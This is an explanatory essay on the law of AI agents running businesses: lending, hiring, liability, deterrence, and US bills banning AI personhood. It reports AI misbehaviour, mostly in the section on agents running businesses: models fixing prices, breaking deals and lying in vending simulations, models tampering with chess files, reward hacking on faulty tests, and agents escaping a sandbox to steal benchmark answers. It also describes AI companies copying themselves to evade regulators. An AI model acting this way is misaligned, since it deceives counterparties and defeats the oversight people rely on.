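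A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the bank might not know how the score was calculated and the scoring company would not have to explain it. Article 22 therefore still applies to a loan decision that an employee signs if the score effectively determined the outcome.

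The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before a lender refuses any customer. It classes software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, unless the software is used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk credit software must manage its risks and design it so that humans can oversee it. Lenders that use it must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments.

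Article 22 and this part of the AI Act protect humans, so neither would normally apply if a European bank's software refused the bicycle company a loan. They might apply if the bank had also assessed the woman herself, perhaps because she was to guarantee the loan.

All these rules assume that the lender is a legal person that uses software to help it decide. An AI agent that was itself the lender could not own the money it lent or sue to get it back. It could not hold a banking licence, or the licence that many American states require for consumer lending, and Delaware's draft law would keep even an AIC out of banking. A borrower who was refused would have no legally recognised lender to demand reasons from.

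An ownerless agent could still lend crypto, but its only real protection against not being repaid would be to take a deposit first. Lending against deposits is about the only form of credit in which neither side needs to be a legal person, unless they disagree about the deposit.

### Hiring at Andon Market

AI agents have already chosen staff for real businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave in the real world, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco on 1 April 2026 and put an agent named Luna in charge. blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, and that Luna then posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone.

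Luna hired two full-time workers, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Their legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* quotes a part-time employee who was one of three people hired, which would fit with the other two working full-time. The employee called the work "the easiest job I've ever had", partly because Luna barely supervised anyone.

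Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day on matters such as prices, stock and staff schedules, most of them without human input. Luna consults a "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The shop was answering people who suspected a stunt, so it had a reason to emphasise Luna's independence.

A worker dismissed in August 2026 had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Accounts differ on how independently Luna acted. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) attributes the decision to Luna. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, and that humans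 then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Either way, Andon Labs ended the employment, because Luna was never a party to it. Who decided would matter more under a rule like the EU's for platform workers, which requires a human to make the decision to dismiss. Andon Labs might satisfy such a rule if its reviewers knew the facts and were free to keep the worker on, but probably not if they approved whatever Luna recommended, like the bank employee who always follows the score.

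Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent advertised for a barista, screened and interviewed applicants, and made job offers. Lichtenberg reports that the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. This suggests an AI manager can run a workplace acceptably, but the inspection probably did not establish whether the agent selected staff lawfully.

In the EU, recruitment falls under the same two laws as credit. The GDPR's preamble mentions online recruiting without human intervention alongside online loans. The AI Act's high-risk list includes software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or makes decisions about promotion and dismissal. These rules also apply from 2 December 2027, and employers will have to inform workers before using such software on them. One reason for concern is what happened when Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool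 on ten years of its own hiring data. According to JURIST, the tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", and Amazon scrapped it before using it to evaluate candidates.

### Errands for agents on RentAHuman

Andon Labs accepted the role of employer from the start. It is less clear who the employer is on RentAHuman, a site where agents post tasks for people. An agent can search for workers by skill, location and price. More than 776,000 people had signed up within weeks of the launch, according to the platform. Tasks have included checking that a shop's address exists, holding up a sign for a photograph and watering a tree.

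JURIST names three parties that could be on the other side of the contract: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. The rules on software contracts point mainly to the account's owner, because the agent is the owner's tool. A developer who only sold the agent has a weaker connection to the contract, much as a telephone's maker is not a party to orders placed by phone. The platform might be liable if it promised payment in its terms.

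Whether the worker is an employee is a separate question, and courts have disagreed about it for years in ride-hailing cases. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. A Dutch appeal court ruled the other way on similar drivers in January 2026. JURIST argues that RentAHuman strengthens the case for employment, because an agent may specify a task so exactly that the worker has no room for judgment. That is plausible for someone who takes instructions from the same agent every day, but less convincing for someone who waters one tree, since a single short errand looks more like a customer's order than a job.

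Splitting a job into small tasks also makes it harder to assign criminal responsibility. In a hypothetical example from JURIST, an agent has to learn someone's daily routine. It pays one person to note when the target leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to report which car is parked outside. None of them knows about the others. If the account's owner asked the agent to follow the target, that instruction is evidence of intent. But an agent given a broader goal might devise the plan itself, and a prosecutor might then find nobody who intended it.

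### Wages, tax and injuries

The company employs the two bicycle mechanics, so someone must soon examine the documents showing that they may work in the United States and attest, under penalty of perjury, that the documents appear genuine. The agent can send reminders and fill in the form, but it cannot commit perjury, so the company needs a human for this step.

The company must also deduct income tax and social security contributions from the mechanics' wages, add its own contributions and send the money to the IRS. If it does not, limited liability may not protect the people in charge, because the IRS can recover the deducted money from any individual who was responsible for paying it over and wilfully failed to. A founder who left payroll to the agent and then ignored the IRS's letters would be at risk.

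Liability for unpaid wages works in a similar way. Federal wage law defines "employer" to include any person who acts in the employer's interest in relation to an employee, and courts have used this to hold individual managers liable. The agent that sets the mechanics' shifts is not a person, so the mechanics would have to claim their wages from the woman. Her liability would depend largely on how much control she had kept, which gives a cautious founder a reason to leave staff matters entirely to the software.

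Suppose a mechanic is hurt by a badly maintained repair stand. Most American states require employers to buy insurance that pays injured workers without proof of fault, and in return the workers usually cannot sue the employer for negligence. If the agent never bought the policy, the mechanic can generally sue the company, though it may have little left after paying its lender. Some states also have a fund for workers whose employers were uninsured. If faulty software caused the accident, the mechanic might also have a claim against the developer.

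Someone who falls while watering a tree on a RentAHuman job is worse off if the law treats them as an independent contractor rather than an employee. They must handle their own taxes, no employer's insurance covers them, and they have to prove that somebody was negligent. They can probably still find out who hired them. JURIST found that payments run through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so a bank has a record of whose money paid for the errand. If an ownerless agent had paid in crypto from its own wallet, the payment might not be traceable to anyone. The worker could keep the fee but would have to claim for the injury from the platform, the landowner or their own insurer.

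## The case for reserving these acts for humans

A legislature could close gaps in the law one at a time, including the one that affects an injured worker who cannot trace a payment. Supporters of human-only rules think these gaps have a common cause. Companies own, borrow and hire in their own names, but they have nearly always had humans inside them whom a court could question and punish.

### A human at the end of the chain

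Non-human legal persons have existed for two thousand years, Shruti Rajagopalan writes in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). They include Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the law could "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". In India, for example, an idol can own a temple's land, but a human manager leases it out and answers to the courts. AI agents reverse this arrangement because they can do an officeholder's work without having any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human holds the responsible post.

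Rajagopalan then tests five kinds of liability: the law of representatives, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All five fail when nobody can identify the agent's developer or user, because there is no one to hold responsible. Making the agent a legal person would not be enough. A victim could sue the agent, but it would still have no representative and no assets, and the court could not make it stop.

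This argument covers any act that can harm someone, but it requires only that somebody can be found afterwards. It doesn't establish that this person must be human. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry system that would tie every agent to an identified legal person, which could be the bicycle company. Requiring a human therefore needs a separate justification, and most supporters cite deterrence.

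### Deterrence

In June 2026 President Javier Milei defended Argentina's bill for AI-run companies in the Financial Times. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper, and La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) prints long extracts from the reply. Harari argues that human chief executives want their company to succeed and fear its bankruptcy, but as living creatures they care even more about their own freedom and dread ten years in prison. An AI chief executive, he argues, would have only the corporate motives. It would not fear prison, and because bankruptcy would end its existence, it might do anything to avoid it.

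Pearson quotes Rajagopalan's similar point that AI "can act intelligently, but only humans respond to the incentives the law creates".

*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a paper by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which argues that an AI-run company can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose an AI-run bicycle importer could make $200,000 by selling brakes that it knows are faulty, with a one-in-five chance of a $500,000 fine. The expected fine is $100,000, so the company would gain $100,000 on average. A human manager at a rival importer would also have to consider a one-in-five chance of prosecution, and few employees would risk prison to raise their employer's profits.

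In Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, Milei answers that courts already punish companies without jailing them, by imposing fines, seizing assets or dissolving the company. An agent that valued its own survival or resources would try to avoid these penalties, and might calculate the risks more carefully than a human. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) also argues that the law can steer an agent directly, by making its goals harder to reach when it misbehaves.

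Harari and Milei both imagine an agent that wants its company to survive, but they disagree about what it would do under threat. Each could be right about a different company. Milei's penalties might keep an agent honest when its company is profitable and has plenty to lose, but a court can take almost nothing from a company that is about to fail. If the bicycle company cannot make its next payment and its agent considers inventing sales figures to get a second loan, a larger fine adds little to the threat of bankruptcy. A human director in the same position could still go to prison. The deterrence argument for requiring a human is therefore most persuasive for companies near insolvency, which is also when fraud is most tempting.

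The argument supports making a human answerable for an act, but not requiring that human to perform it. It also applies more strongly to some acts than to others. Lying on a loan application is a crime, but failing to repay an honest loan generally is not. Hiring a mechanic is ordinary business, but an employer commits an offence if it deliberately keeps the tax it deducts from the mechanic's wages. Buying 40 chains hardly needs a human, because if the company doesn't pay, the wholesaler wants its money and has little interest in having anyone imprisoned.

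### Agents left to run a business

Deterrence matters partly because AI agents may break the rules when cheating would benefit them. In Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, a translation of the same column, Harari cites experiments by Palisade Research in which advanced models played chess against a powerful engine. Some models manipulated the game's files or settings when they were almost certain to lose. Harari asks what would happen if the game were a country's economy.

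More direct evidence now comes from Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market, which also tests models on simulated vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the standard version, in which a model runs a business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The main score is an average over five runs.

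In the summer of 2026, a competitive version of the vending machine simulation pitted Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 against one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 agreed to fix prices while secretly lowering its own and lied to suppliers.

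TechFeed, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and did not mention it for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also went into wholesale without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, had behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in the vending test the model planned to supply a competitor wholesale, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

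In the United States, price-fixing is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison for individuals, so this is the kind of conduct Harari has in mind. But the tests don't show that the same models would fix prices with real money. The reports include no comparison with human players, who also bluff and break promises in business games. Opus 5 won and broke the most agreements. Dishonesty may have helped it win, but a single contest among three models isn't enough to tell how much was due to skill at pricing.

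Anthropic had reported five days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Andon Labs and Anthropic used different tests, which may explain why their results differ. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that a model isn't safe just because it may know it is in a simulation, since nobody has shown that models distinguish tests from real life the way people distinguish video games from it. His warning is fair, but the results still come from a simulation rather than a field trial. The accounts of Luna's real shop describe forgetfulness and light supervision but don't mention cartels.

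Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows more precisely what can make an agent cheat. AI agents wrote code that had to pass several tests, one of which was faulty. Agents were honest if they handed in working code and accepted the failed test, or if they pointed out the fault. They cheated if they tailored their code to the faulty test, against their instructions. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

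Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file showing each teammate's earlier code and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated, although the file was still empty and they had nobody to copy. A further experiment showed that the cause was a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

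This result complicates Rajagopalan's remark about incentives. The agents responded strongly to an incentive, but it led them to satisfy the check and ignore the rule. A lender whose software approves any application with sales above a certain figure might give a borrower's agent a similar incentive. However, responding to a sentence about what counts as success is different from responding to the threat of a fine, which Vaid's experiments with that sentence did not test.

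Agents have also broken rules outside simulations. Pearson recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment, got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The state could sue because a company ran the agents. The case therefore supports having a responsible legal person, but it provides less evidence about whether the threat of prison would have made the agents' designers more careful.

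### Access to banks, courts and politics

Harari's column also argues that legal personhood brings many other powers with it. Once a company registers, it can own property, open accounts, employ people and go to court, and in many places it can put money into politics. HitRecord's *Should AI have legal personhood* gives a similar list and adds that millions of agents could be investing, suing and donating at once, without human supervision.

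The premise is that lawmakers granted these powers together because they assumed humans would use them. In the United States, for example, a 2010 Supreme Court decision lets companies spend unlimited amounts on political advertising that they do not coordinate with a candidate, although they still may not donate directly to federal candidates. The court regarded companies as associations of citizens. If an AI agent ran the bicycle company and campaigned against a new lending law, the advertisements might not express any citizen's opinion.

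Harari also thinks the decision will be hard to reverse. In a speech at Davos in January, published as the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he pointed out that bots had acted as persons on social media for a decade before governments decided whether they should. He warned that if you wait another ten years to decide the same question for financial markets and courts, "somebody else will already have decided it for you".

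Harari cites the Dutch East India Company, which Milei had praised as the pioneer of limited liability. In 1619 the company captured the port of Jayakarta, burned it and built Batavia there as the capital of a private empire. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) adds that the company slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands for resisting its trade monopoly. Historians call the company a "company state", and Harari warns that Argentina could become an "AI state", a country in effect ruled by non-human corporations.

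But humans ran the Dutch East India Company, and the threat of prison did not protect the Banda islanders, so the example is better evidence against letting companies have armies and colonies than for requiring human directors. Harari's reply is that people might find AI-run companies even harder to rebel against. That is plausible, since a human official can lose heart or change sides, but it is still a prediction.

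Access matters most when somebody forms a company or opens its bank account, because the other powers follow. This argument supports requiring a human to hold a position, such as owner or director, before the company gains those powers. Once that human is in place, the argument gives no reason to have them sign each loan or interview each worker. A legislature could also let AI-run companies trade while barring them from political spending. A ban on AI personhood alone would not work because, as Hoel and Aguirre point out, the danger comes from an ordinary company run by software, as in Bayern's plan for an LLC without members.

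### Copies that leave their debts behind

Hoel and Aguirre worry most that software, unlike people, can copy itself. They call AI-run companies machine corporations, or M-corps. In their scenario, as Markovic describes it, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows companies run through blockchain rules, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges all at once, moves to sister companies whatever the regulator could reach, and creates new companies to hold it.

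Scaled down, the bicycle business could do the same:

1. The agent borrows $50,000 through Company A and buys stock.
2. It forms Company B, with a copy of the same software in charge.
3. Company A sells its bicycles and customer list to Company B for very little.
4. Company A stops paying, and the lender sues a company with an empty warehouse.

Human fraudsters already do this, and creditors can ask a court to undo transfers that a company made to escape its debts. However, each case requires lawyers and takes months, while an agent may be able to form another company in a few minutes for a filing fee. Hoel and Aguirre also expect problems with evidence, because guilt often depends on intention. The evidence of an M-corp's intentions may be spread across millions or even billions of documents of machine reasoning, perhaps in a form that people cannot read.

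Copying also weakens the threat of dissolution, which Milei relies on. If the same software runs 50 companies, dissolving one doesn't end the software, so the threat may not produce either the caution Milei expects or the desperation Harari fears. CLS Blue Sky Blog makes a related point: "Punishing Claude to deter Qwen would do no good." A court would need to know which agent made the decision, and whether the one in front of it is that agent, a copy or a different one with other goals.

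In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) gives replication as a reason to refuse legal personhood to any artefact. She writes that no artefact can be a human's peer, and singles out those that people can manufacture and quickly replicate. Replication affects democracy most clearly where the law counts persons. For example, a limit on how much each donor may give achieves little if one donor can create 10,000 more. Ordinary companies already raise this problem, but creating more of them takes their owners some work.

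A human cannot be duplicated to escape a penalty. British courts, for instance, can ban somebody from being a director of any company, including new ones, for up to 15 years. If each new company needs an accountable human, a regulator can also find all the companies tied to one person by searching for that person's name. This is why Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it. They admit they have not worked out how to stop people from hiring themselves out for the role, or how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

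The copying argument therefore applies to forming and owning companies, and to large transfers between them. It also applies to borrowing, because the copies leave debts behind. It supports requiring a human to hold a position in the company and answer for what the company does. A human signature on the loan would protect the lender only if it also let the lender find the person who controlled the next company.

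### Gradual loss of control

Suppose that every AI agent obeyed the law and every company had a human who could go to prison. Some people would still object to AI-run companies because of what would happen to everyone else. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call the process "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper of that name. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
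2. As AI does more of this work for less money, competition pushes companies and governments to replace people.
3. The less they need people, the less reason they have to serve them, and the less people can gain by striking, quitting or withholding taxes.
4. The companies that depend least on people grow richest, and can use their wealth to shape laws and culture in their own favour.

This can happen without anyone seizing power or any AI system disobeying. Imagine two bicycle shops that each sell 1,000 bicycles a year. One pays a human manager $60,000, and the other spends $3,000 on an AI agent that does the job equally well. The second shop can charge $57 less per bicycle and make the same profit. The first owner may prefer a human manager, but customers will probably buy the cheaper bicycle.

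Management scholars saw part of this trend before AI agents existed. Jerry Davis, in IMD's *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, describes how firms such as Nike separated design from production, and how Uber then let companies hire labour by the task. Each change let companies contract out work their employees used to do, until a company with no employees began to look feasible. AI agents could also replace the remaining managers.

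At Davos, Harari said that AI systems might build a financial system too complex for any human brain, leaving politicians to govern an economy they could not understand. He compared leaders who expect AI to remain a servant with the British king who, in the traditional story, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that their employer was weak, and took the country. In the future Harari describes, leaders might hand over power gradually because each handover worked well.

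People disagree about how likely any of this is. In *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?*, the AI researcher Byrnes offers the title question as a way to find out where they disagree. Some expect AI systems to remain tools, either inevitably or because ordinary regulation will keep them so. Others think that keeping control would be an unprecedented challenge. There is little evidence about the full process because most of it has not happened yet. States funded by oil revenue are a partial parallel. Political scientists have long argued that governments answer less to their citizens when they don't need to tax them, though others dispute how general the pattern is.

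The argument's second premise is stronger than its third. Businesses replace expensive labour when something cheaper works as well. But people who lose their bargaining power as workers may still vote, own shares and tax companies through their government, which could act while those powers last. Kulveit and colleagues reply that votes and laws also depend on institutions that AI would change at the same time.

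This is the only argument of the four that supports requiring a human to perform an act. If the concern is that people will lose their place in the economy and the knowledge needed to run it, humans would have to keep deciding who gets a loan, whom to hire and what to invest in, even where software could do it more cheaply. A director who is only accountable for an agent's decisions would not help much. Signing a company's formation papers matters far less, because it happens once and teaches the signer almost nothing about the business.

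Such a rule would also have to cover a large part of the economy. If a country reserved only business loans above $50,000, its lenders would keep some human loan officers while everything around them was automated. The officers would have to do the work themselves, because someone who only signs what an agent has drafted will not be able to take over from it later.

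## American bills that bar AI from personhood, office and property

The state bills would let software assess loans and interview mechanics, but deny AI systems the legal status of a person, spouse, owner or company officer. Four states have enacted a ban on AI personhood. Longer bills in Ohio and Missouri would also stop AI systems from holding company posts or owning property, but none of these has become law.

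### Four short laws

The earliest ban, Idaho's HB 720, had little to do with AI, although it denied personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". The governor signed it on 31 March 2022, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), eight months before the release of ChatGPT. East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'* reports that its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, mainly wanted to prevent legal rights for nature. She said some groups wanted personhood for non-human things to limit access to natural resources. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) expressly preserves the status of companies that the state already recognised.

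North Dakota followed in 2023, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and Utah in 2024. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects, among other things. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024) defines "governmental entity" to include courts and the Legislature. A later legislature could still repeal the law, so in practice it mostly binds judges and local governments.

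The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, challenged the Utah law in January 2025, arguing that legislators cannot dictate legal conclusions to courts. The case was still pending that April. The Utah Attorney General's Office replied in *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025) that the law "merely codifies a long-standing principle of law". That description is accurate for AI, because no AI system had legal personhood before the law passed, though the state has a reason to play down a statute it is defending.

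Tennessee's law is the only one of the four that is mainly about AI. FastDemocracy's *Statutes and Codification* records that it became law on 28 April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate. It excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. LegiList's *SB 837* describes a broader original bill that also excluded AI from the terms "life" and "natural person". Companies still count as persons, as they did in the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837 Latest Draft* (2025).

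AI Frontiers points out that the enacted laws do not address whether an AI agent may run a company. Bayern's LLC, which follows software after its last member has left, would therefore be as lawful in these states as it was before.

### Bills that have not passed

Ohio's HB 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, goes much further. *House Bill 469*, the Ohio House of Representatives' status page, lists three hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. The committee, which Claggett chairs, had not approved the bill as of the page's April 2026 copy. The bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it.

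Missouri legislators introduced the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" in 2025 as HB 1462, which BillTrack50 (2025) lists as dead on 16 May of that year. They reintroduced it in 2026 as HB 1769. A House committee merged it with a similar bill and approved the combined bill by 10 votes to 0, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. The legislation tracker UnGovr reports that the combined bill died when the session ended.

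Senator Mike Moon's version, SB 859, had a hearing on 4 March 2026, the last action that LegiList's *SB 859* records. SB 1012, the version that got furthest, passed the Senate on 6 May, but FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence* shows that a House committee voted "Do Not Pass" six days later.

AI Frontiers counts such bills in 12 states since 2022, including one in Wisconsin. Legislators have also proposed them in Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Washington, but none of those states was among the four with a ban in September 2026.

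### Ohio's bill, clause by clause

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as problem solving, and produces outputs by computation. Even simple rules-based logic qualifies. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University told the committee that the definition would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation, as Evans reports in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). This breadth matters mainly for the bill's rules on supervision and liability, which use the same definition. It hardly affects the ban on personhood, since nobody wants such tools to be legal persons. Claggett has promised to tighten the definition.

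The Ohio bill declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and forbids treating them as conscious or self-aware. This would change little in business law, where legal personhood does not depend on sentience. The declaration does not depend on evidence, so it would also apply to a future system that did have experiences.

**Marriage.** The bill would make any marriage to an AI system void. Supporters say this would stop AI from making financial or medical decisions for a human spouse. The bill doesn't mention powers of attorney, documents that people can also use to appoint someone to make such decisions. It probably doesn't need to, because Ohio's statute on financial powers of attorney already requires the appointee to be a person.

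The bill would bar AI systems from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any company or partnership, and would void any such appointment. Directors must already be natural persons. In company law, "manager" usually means someone who runs an LLC, but the bill doesn't define the word, so a court might apply it to a shop manager such as Luna at Andon Market. Even then, only the appointment would be void. If Luna had ordered stock from an Ohio wholesaler, the order would probably still bind Andon Labs, because the law on electronic agents does not depend on the software's job title.

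**Property.** The bill would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Existing law already prevents them from owning anything, but the bill adds a rule that assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with" an AI system belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Those may be three different people, and the bill gives none of them priority. Read literally, the rule could also give a saver's retirement fund to the investment firm whose software manages it. A court would surely avoid that result, but it would have to ignore the word "managed" to do so.

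**Liability.** Under the bill, the owner or user who "directed or employed" the AI would be responsible for any harm it causes, even through misuse. Developers and manufacturers would be responsible for defects. The bill defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system, so a developer might also be liable for misuse as an owner, although Claggett told reporters that the bill would not blame developers when somebody misuses sound software.

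It is also unclear whether owners would be liable even if they had done nothing wrong. The main liability clause does not mention fault, but under the next clause poor supervision may be evidence of negligence, which would hardly matter if owners were liable regardless of fault.

The witnesses disagreed about what product liability law already covers. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, argued that existing law is enough and called the bill's liability rules "an existential risk" for developers. Scott replied that product liability generally does not cover software, because it is not tangible property. If Scott is right, holding developers liable "consistent with principles of product liability", as the bill proposes, may not help victims much.

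Under the remaining clauses, an AI system cannot bear liability itself, and developers and owners must prioritise safety and report serious accidents. The bill names no authority to receive these reports and sets no penalty for failing to send them. Strohacker notes in the legislature's official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

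The bill does not require that a human be responsible in court, although Claggett says that under it "the human is responsible before the court". An owner can be a corporation, and the bill does not require the corporation to have a human in it. The bill excludes AI systems from certain roles but does not reserve those roles for humans, so a company can still fill many of them.

### Companies with too little money

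Both states' bills address companies that cannot pay for the harm their AI causes. Courts can sometimes set limited liability aside and make a company's owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 859* would let courts do this after an AI system causes significant harm, in any of three situations:

- Someone deliberately gave an AI subsidiary too little money, in order to avoid paying damages.
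- Someone used a corporate structure to hide or deflect liability.
- A parent company or major stakeholder controlled the AI decisions directly while trying to shelter behind layers of companies.

Ohio's bill lists almost the same situations but starts from the opposite presumption. Parent companies and stakeholders would not be liable through veil-piercing for violations of the bill unless the victim proved one of the three situations.

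Suppose the bicycle company puts its delivery robots in a subsidiary with $500 and no insurance, and a robot causes a $200,000 injury. Under either bill, the victim could rely on the subsidiary's lack of money only by showing that somebody intended to escape damages. If the woman had never thought about accidents, a Missouri court could perhaps still apply ordinary veil-piercing law. Ohio's bill appears to rule that out, although another sentence in it forbids using corporate protections to evade responsibility for direct harm.

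Neither version would do much for the lender. These provisions concern harm and damages, and an unpaid $50,000 loan is normally just a debt.

The clause appears in the Missouri House of Representatives' summary of *HB 1462* and, without the phrase about the corporate veil, in its summary of *HB 1769*. The *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769*, which won a unanimous committee vote, removed the clause. It also protected developers and deployers from punitive damages and criminal liability for negligence if they followed a risk-management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. These changes made the substitute the least useful version for someone injured by a thinly funded company.

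### Three test cases

A supermarket program that approves shift rotas meets the Ohio bill's definition of AI, but approving rotas does not make it an officer or director. It is probably not a "manager" either, unless a court reads that word very broadly. The supermarket could keep using it, but because rotas affect people's welfare, the bill would require "proper oversight", a phrase it does not define.

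If an AI agent held the keys to a crypto wallet, Ohio's bill would forbid recognising it as able to control the coins and would assign them to whoever is responsible for the agent. But whoever had the keys could still transfer the coins. If the bicycle company's agent had the keys, a court could order the company to pay, and the company would have to get its agent to make the transfer. If the agent had no owner and its creator was unknown, the court would have nobody to order to pay.

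One criticism of the bill here is that a court has to deal with whoever actually controls an asset, whatever a statute declares. A judge who could not acknowledge that the agent had the key would struggle to write a sensible order. The judge might avoid the problem by reading "controlling" to mean having a legal right of control, much as courts recognise that a thief has a car without treating the thief as its owner. Making the agent a legal person would not fully solve the problem, because the agent could still refuse to reveal the key when it was a defendant.

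Suppose the bicycle company's human manager approves every proposal from the agent within seconds. The agent holds no post, so Ohio's bill and SB 859 probably do not apply, unless a court decides that the agent is in effect serving in a "similar role". The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* comes closer to covering this case, because it would also bar AI from "final decision-making authority" over matters such as corporate governance, major transactions and financial reporting. The Senate amended the bill before passing it, so the final wording may differ.

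Even under the committee's wording, the result depends on who has formal authority. The bicycle company's manager could refuse the agent's next proposal, so a human still makes the final decision. Bayern's LLC is different because its operating agreement requires it to obey the software. The committee's text would probably void that arrangement, leaving a company with property and debts but nobody able to act for it.

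| Case | The four enacted laws | Ohio HB 469 and Missouri SB 859 | Missouri SB 1012, committee version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software approves shift rotas | No effect | Allowed with oversight | Allowed with documented oversight |
| Agent holds the keys to a wallet | Agent cannot be the legal owner | Coins belong to the person responsible for the agent | Same as Ohio and SB 859 |
| Human manager always follows the agent | No effect | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
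| Operating agreement requires obedience to the agent | No effect | Unclear | Probably void |

### The sponsors' reasons

In practice, Claggett mainly wants to stop people from blaming their software. Claggett told reporters that courts must state clearly that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill because it would stop a company from deploying an AI system and then disclaiming responsibility for what its "agent" did. Air Canada tried much the same defence and lost even without such a statute, but a clear rule could still spare victims some litigation.

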